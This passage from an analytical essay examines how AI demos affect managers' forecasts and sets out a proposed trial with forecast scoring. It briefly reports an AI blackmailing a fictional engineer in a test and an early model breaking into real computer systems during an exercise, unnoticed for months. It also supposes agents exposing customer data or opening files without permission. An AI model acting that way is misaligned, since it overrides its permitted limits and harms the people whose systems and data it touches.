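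Others suggested choosing a demo based on why someone doubts the risk. A demo of ability can worry people who think powerful AI is centuries away, and ChatGPT probably did this for many of them. A demo of misbehaviour can worry people who expect a very intelligent AI to be kind. Nobody can safely demonstrate an AI taking over the world, so people who accept both points but expect humans to stay in control will have to judge that risk from arguments.

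A sceptic also replied, and agreed that "nothing surprising happened" was a fair summary of his position. He named a few results that would change his mind, but said that seeing an AI pursue a goal it had been given never would. His demand seems reasonable, and it makes the disagreement easier to settle because both sides can say in advance what they expect to see.

Another commenter defended demos by arguing that if people could gain influence by warning of dangers they never had to demonstrate, little would favour true warnings over false ones. Byrnes answered that arguments can be sound without a demonstration, and that people should judge them on their merits. But most managers and lawmakers don't have time to work through the technical arguments, so a demo may give them one of the few claims about AI risk that they can partly check.

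Most managers, unlike the informed optimists Byrnes had in mind, couldn't have predicted what a model would do in a given test, so a demo will often surprise them and should change their beliefs about how AI can behave. But they may be much more like the people who trust institutions. A manager who thinks "our IT department would never allow that" won't learn otherwise from watching an AI blackmail a fictional engineer.

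### The danger shown and the dangers left out

A vivid demo could make people overestimate the danger it shows, since people tend to think events are more likely when they can easily picture them. None of the organisers measured whether this happened. Comments like "wake-up call" and "that's terrifying" show how strongly an audience reacted, but a wildly exaggerated demo might well have drawn the same comments. The organisers also wanted their demos to succeed, and the Center for AI Policy said it hoped to motivate Congress to pass laws.

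A manager who overestimates one danger may neglect a larger one. Suppose a company's AI agents make ten unnoticed mistakes a month, each costing $1,000, for a total of $120,000 a year. The company also has a 3% chance this year of losing $1 million to a scammer who imitates the chief executive's voice, an expected loss of $30,000. If a voice-cloning demo leads the manager to believe that the chance is 20%, the expected loss from the scam will seem to be $200,000, and the company may buy fraud protection before it pays anyone to check the agents' work.

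Weber's article also suggests that people may neglect some risks because they have only so much capacity for worry. In one example, farmers in Argentina became more worried about the climate after seeing a forecast of a dry spring, and less worried about political risks that hadn't changed. Weber also described people who took one precaution against a danger and then stopped, as if it had dealt with the whole problem. Similarly, a board that sees a deepfake demo and bans staff from approving payments by phone might feel that it has dealt with AI risk.

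The best evidence on AI indicates that worry may be less limited than Weber suggested, at least among the public. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and the UK. Reading about AI as a threat to humanity's survival made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation. However, the participants read short texts instead of watching a demo, and a company's budget and a board's time are still limited.

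A famous demo can also lead people to check for the wrong thing later. Many people who know only one fact about AI misbehaviour probably know about the blackmail test. The Next Web (2026) reported in May that every Claude model released since October 2025 had scored zero on it, a perfect score, so by that measure the problem had gone away. But in January 2026, three months into that run, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into real computer systems during a test, and nobody noticed until August. It was trying to finish the exercise it had been given, not to save itself or threaten anybody.

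## How can a demo be run so that forecasts improve?

Most problems with demos come from how people run them, so a company can avoid many of these problems. The seven-step procedure below turns a hands-on demo into a trial on the team's real tasks. Researchers have studied several of the steps, but mostly outside AI, and there is no known test of all seven together.

| Step | The fault it addresses | Where researchers have studied something similar |
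|---|---|---|
| Record forecasts before the session | Nobody can tell afterwards what the session changed | Physics lessons |
| Draw tasks at random from real work | The presenter picks tasks that the agent nearly always completes | No known test of its effect on forecasts |
| Follow each task to a usable result | The session leaves out the last mile | Software written by AI |
| Have someone who does the job check it | The manager misses errors that look right | Software written by AI |
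| Show base rates from many runs | A few tasks can't reveal rare failures | Gambles and guessing games |
| Repeat every few months | Impressions go out of date | World politics, indirectly |
| Score the forecasts | Managers don't find out how wrong they were | World politics |

### Tasks and forecasts

The manager lists the work the team finished in the past three months and draws ten tasks with a random number generator. The manager should remove any off-limits tasks, such as confidential ones, before the draw.

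If every task has an equal chance of being picked for the demo, long tasks will be underrepresented relative to the time they take. Suppose a team answered 90 queries that took five minutes each and wrote 10 contracts that took five hours each. About nine in ten of the tasks picked would be queries, although contracts took 87% of the team's time. A manager who wants to forecast hours saved should make each task's chance of being picked proportional to the time it took.

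Before anyone starts the agent, the manager writes down a probability that it will complete each task and answers longer-term questions, such as how many hours the team will spend on contracts in six months. It's easy to collect these answers too late. In *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment with Microsoft's Copilot assistant, participants didn't report their beliefs about AI until they had completed a task, so the experiment can't show how that task changed those beliefs.

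Writing down a prediction may also help people learn from what they see. Crouch, Fagen and colleagues (2004), in *Classroom demonstrations*, studied seven demonstrations in a physics course with 133 students. Each week some groups just watched, some predicted the outcome first, some predicted it and then discussed the result, and some saw no demonstration. At the end of the term, the students took a test on the same situations:

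| | Correct outcome | Correct explanation | Class time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstration | 61% | 22% | 0 minutes |
| Watched | 70% | 24% | 11 minutes |
| Predicted, then watched | 77% | 30% | 13 minutes |
| Predicted, watched and discussed | 82% | 32% | 21 minutes |

Students who only watched a physics demonstration were barely better at explaining the physics than students who hadn't seen it. Predicting the outcome first took just two more minutes and seems to have helped, even though only 26% of the predictions were right. But the difference between watching and predicting first is small enough to be due to chance. The teacher also gives students the correct explanation after a physics demonstration, while a manager may never find out why an agent failed.

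### Who decides whether a task succeeded?

An agent's work can pass a test and still be unusable. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source software reviewed 296 code changes written by AI. All the changes in the main analysis had passed automated tests, but the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. Some changes were badly written, while others broke other code or didn't fix the original problem.

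The AI models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and today's may well do better. The tested models also had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally get comments and try again. A company should decide in advance whether the agent will also get comments and a second attempt, and should count the time people spend on the comments.

The most useful part of METR's method was having the maintainers also review human-written changes, without telling them which were which. The projects had already accepted all of those human-written changes in the past, yet the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore measured the AI models against 68% rather than 100%. A company can copy this by mixing some of its staff's finished work with the agent's. For example, if a lawyer accepts six out of ten contracts from the agent and seven out of ten from colleagues, the agent is only slightly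 behind the staff.

### Scoring ten forecasts

Suppose a manager gives the agent a 90% chance of completing each of ten tasks, and it completes six. The manager's Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, is

$$\frac{6 \times (0.9-1)^2 + 4 \times (0.9-0)^2}{10} = \frac{0.06 + 3.24}{10} = 0.33$$

Saying 60% each time would have scored

$$\frac{6 \times (0.6-1)^2 + 4 \times (0.6-0)^2}{10} = \frac{0.96 + 1.44}{10} = 0.24$$

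The manager would have done better by answering 50% every time, which scores 0.25 whatever the outcomes. Nearly all of the manager's 0.33 comes from the four failures, because a confident forecast adds a lot to the score when it's wrong.

Nobody could have known beforehand that 60% was the right number. A forecast that separated easy tasks from hard ones could have scored much better than giving 60% to every task. If the manager had given 80% to the six tasks that succeeded and 30% to the four that failed, the score would have been 0.06, so it's worth asking for a separate forecast for each task. A manager who gives the same answer ten times may not know what makes a task hard for the agent.

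A manager who expected an agent to succeed 90% of the time, then saw it complete six of ten tasks, should lower that estimate for this kind of work. An agent with a true 90% success rate would complete six or fewer of ten tasks only about 1% of the time. The size of the change depends on the evidence behind the 90%. If that evidence was good, equivalent to about ten earlier tasks, the new estimate should be $(9+6)/20$, or 75%. If it came from a vendor's demo and was equivalent to about two tasks, the new estimate should be $(1.8+6)/12$, or 65%.

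The manager should also look at what the failures had in common. If all four involved scanned documents, the best forecast is much lower than 65% for the next scanned document and higher than 65% for other work.

Six successes in ten tasks are reasonably consistent with any true success rate between about 26% and 88%, so the manager can't tell an agent that succeeds half the time from one that succeeds three quarters of the time. The manager has also learned almost nothing about a failure that happens once in 200 tasks, and has little reason to change a forecast of how fast agents will improve.

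### Base rates beside the session

Results from many other runs can fill some of these gaps. Suppose an independent test found that the same agent completed 150 of 200 similar tasks. If those tasks were just like the team's, the manager should add the results to the team's six successes out of ten, which gives 156 out of 210, or 74%. Published tests are usually less relevant. A manager who counts the 200 tasks as equivalent to 20 of the team's own would estimate 21 out of 30, or 70%.

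People tend to give too much weight to what they saw for themselves. In *Subjective integration of probabilistic information from experience and description*, Shlomi (2014) asked 162 students to estimate the share of red chips in a bag. They saw one sample chip by chip and read a summary of another sample of the same size. The two samples deserved equal weight, but on average students gave 60% of the weight to the one they had watched. About two thirds of them favored the sample they had watched, though some clearly favored the summary.

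In the example above, this bias would cause only a small error. A manager who gave 60% of the weight to the ten tasks would estimate a success rate of 66%. The bias matters more for rare failures. If the independent test found one serious error in 200 tasks and the session had none, the same weighting would lower the manager's estimate of the risk from 0.5% to 0.2%.

It's less clear when to show the base rates. In *The effect of safe experience on a warnings' impact*, Barron, Leider and Stack (2008) had students choose 100 times between a button that paid 10 cents and one that paid 13 cents but had a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $15. Half read a warning about the loss at the start, and half after 50 choices. Over the last 50 choices, the students warned late chose the risky button 19% more often, even though both groups now knew the odds. The analysis included only 58 people, so the difference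 could be due to chance. The risky button also paid slightly more on average, so choosing it wasn't a mistake.

Barron and colleagues describe a similar pattern with a real drug. After US regulators put their strongest warning on Cisapride, a treatment for stomach problems, its use fell by 17% among new patients and rose by 2% among people who had taken it before. The previous users may have had better reasons to continue, but the case fits the idea that a warning has less effect on people who have already had good results.

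Shlomi's results seem to favour the opposite order, because students gave the summary slightly more weight when it came last. It is probably safest to show managers the base rates before the session and again when they revise their forecasts. Managers are unlikely to ignore the base rates completely. Weiss-Cohen, Konstantinidis and colleagues (2016), in *Incorporating conflicting descriptions into decisions from experience*, found that people who had both a description and their own experience used both, particularly when the two conflicted.

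Another option is to let managers experience the base rate. In *Experiencing Simulated Outcomes*, people answered seven well-known probability problems, with and without the chance to watch simulated outcomes one at a time. Watching improved the answers of people with and without statistical training. Similarly, a manager could click through the results of 200 past runs in random order in ten minutes, at three seconds each. This would be nearly as vivid as a demo, with a large and unselected sample.

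### Can people learn to forecast better?

The best evidence that a short session can improve forecasts comes from a tournament on world politics that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011. Its questions included whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by a given date. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, randomly assigned some of its volunteers to about 45 minutes of training (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*). One version taught people to start from how often similar things had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence.

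The training helped for months afterwards. Among people who worked alone in the first year, trained forecasters scored 0.40 in a question's first week, compared with 0.44 for untrained ones. For yes-or-no questions, the tournament's scores are double the Brier scores used here, so the difference is about 0.02 on this scale. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) covers four years of the project and reports that trained forecasters beat untrained ones by 6% to 12% each year.

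Looking up base rates may be the most valuable habit. In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick a box to show which of ten principles they had used. Only using comparison classes, meaning similar past cases, was clearly linked to better accuracy. But better forecasters might just be more likely to use them.

There is limited evidence that scoring alone improves forecasts. Everyone in the tournament could see their own scores, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of feedback. Untrained people who came back for a second year, after months of scores, did no better than untrained newcomers, which suggests that practice with feedback isn't enough by itself. A company should still score its managers' forecasts, because otherwise it won't know whether the sessions are working, but it should probably spend 45 minutes on training too.

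People who updated their forecasts more often were also more accurate, which gives some support for repeating the session every few months. When people in the tournament gave a forecast of 100% during the first fifth of the period a question was open, they were right only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% in the last fifth.

Mellers and colleagues also found that people who discussed forecasts in teams were more accurate than people who worked alone, so managers could write down their own forecasts and then compare them with colleagues'. But the volunteers in the study had chosen to spend months forecasting, and most of their questions had clear answers within a year, so busy managers forecasting their own company's future may gain less.

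### What was claimed, and what was tested?

A manager with accurate figures can still draw too broad a conclusion from them. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford University policy brief, recommends asking what exactly somebody is claiming, what they tested, and whether the test supports the claim. The brief is based on a longer paper, *Measurement to Meaning* (2025).

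Their main example is GPQA, a set of 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They conclude that a high score is good evidence that an AI can answer questions of this type. It is weaker evidence that the AI can answer advanced questions in other sciences or without a list of options, and very weak evidence that it can reason well in general.

A manager can put the conclusions of a demo in the same order. "The agent drafted three supplier contracts that our lawyer accepted" only reports what happened. "The agent can draft our supplier contracts" needs evidence from more contracts, including unusual ones. "The agent can do our legal team's job" needs evidence about negotiation, advice and everything else the team does. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest asking whether a test covers all the relevant cases and whether its results carry over to other settings, and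 most demos would fail both checks.

The brief doesn't report testing whether these questions improve people's judgement. But they take little effort to ask, and they address the mistake of treating a true belief about what AI can do now as a forecast about jobs.

### The missing trial

An experiment that randomly assigned managers to five groups could answer most of the important questions:

1. No exposure.
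2. Written base rates from many runs.
3. A hands-on demo with prepared tasks.
4. An own-task trial, with ten randomly drawn tasks and an expert check.
5. The same own-task trial with base rates.

Comparing the demo with no exposure would show whether an ordinary demo improves or worsens forecasts. Comparing it with the base rates would show whether managers would learn more from two pages of reading. Comparing the last two groups would show whether base rates still improve forecasts once managers have seen the agent do their own team's work.

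Everyone would make forecasts before learning their group, again just after the session, and again three months later. The questions need to cover different beliefs and resolve within a year:

| Belief | Example question | Resolves after |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Will an agent complete at least eight of ten new tasks drawn from this team's work? | 3 months |
| Capability | Will the record score on the Remote Labor Index rise by at least 10 percentage points? | 6 months |
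| Impact | Will this team's typical time to process an order fall by at least 15%? | 6 months |
| Impact | Will this company employ fewer people in purchasing than today? | 12 months |
| Risk | Will an expert find a serious error in 100 randomly chosen documents that an agent wrote for this team? | 3 months |
| Risk | Will at least ten companies in the trial report that an agent exposed customer data? | 12 months |

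The number of managers depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. For a difference of $d$ standard deviations between two groups, with the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance and an 80% chance of detecting the effect, each group needs

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.960 + 0.842)^2}{d^2}$$

people. With $d = 0.2$ this is about 393, or 1,965 managers across the five groups. *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* reports an experiment with about 2,000, so recruiting that many is possible, although those managers had to watch only a two-minute video.

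An effect of 0.2 standard deviations would be small. In the Good Judgment Project, it would equal about 0.01 on the Brier scale used here, roughly the difference between being 22 and 20 percentage points off. The project's training had an effect of about 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations. However, the forecasters in that analysis had each attempted more than 30 questions. Managers who answered only six would have much noisier average scores, so the same improvement would be harder to detect.

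Recruiting more managers can't make up for asking too few questions, because forecasts about AI tend to be right or wrong together. Asking about individual teams helps because the answers vary between teams. Researchers could also recruit in several waves over two years, so that the result doesn't depend on a single release.

Because the models will change during the trial, running it in waves would also help. Each wave should include all five groups and use one version of the agent throughout. The forecasts should be about whatever is available on the closing date. If a demo goes out of date in four months, that is part of the result, since the same thing would happen to a real manager.

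Managers will also drop out, probably most often from the own-task trials, which take the most work. If disappointed managers leave, those who remain will make the trial look more persuasive than it was. In the tournament, only 7% dropped out in the first year and 3% in the second, but its participants were paid volunteers interested in forecasting. If 20% of managers dropped out, each group would need to start with about 492. Researchers can lose less data by collecting forecasts immediately after the session and settling as many as possible from company records, so that they can score managers who later stop replying. They should also analyze all managers in their original groups, including those who never attended the session.

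Forecasts of serious risks are harder to score because most of these events won't happen within a year. If an agent causes a major data leak at 1% of companies a year, about 20 of the 1,965 managers would see one, assuming they all work for different companies. A manager who correctly says 1% would do better than one who says 5% by an average of only 0.0016 on the Brier score. Researchers could ask every manager how many companies in the trial will have a leak. That question will have an answer, but it gives only one outcome to score. Researchers could also ask about more common events, such as an agent opening a file it had no permission to use, but they would then have to show that people who forecast these well also forecast disasters well. The trial could report only whether each group's estimates of catastrophe rose or fell, without calling the change an improvement.

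Managers can also make their own forecasts come true. A manager who leaves a demo expecting to cut purchasing jobs may cut them, and will then look like a good forecaster even if the remaining staff can't keep up. One solution is to have managers in all five groups forecast results for no-exposure teams they don't run. The demo can't have changed what happens in those teams, and every group would be answering the same questions. Researchers should still ask managers about their own teams, because those are the forecasts that affect real decisions, but should measure errors and delays as well as headcount.
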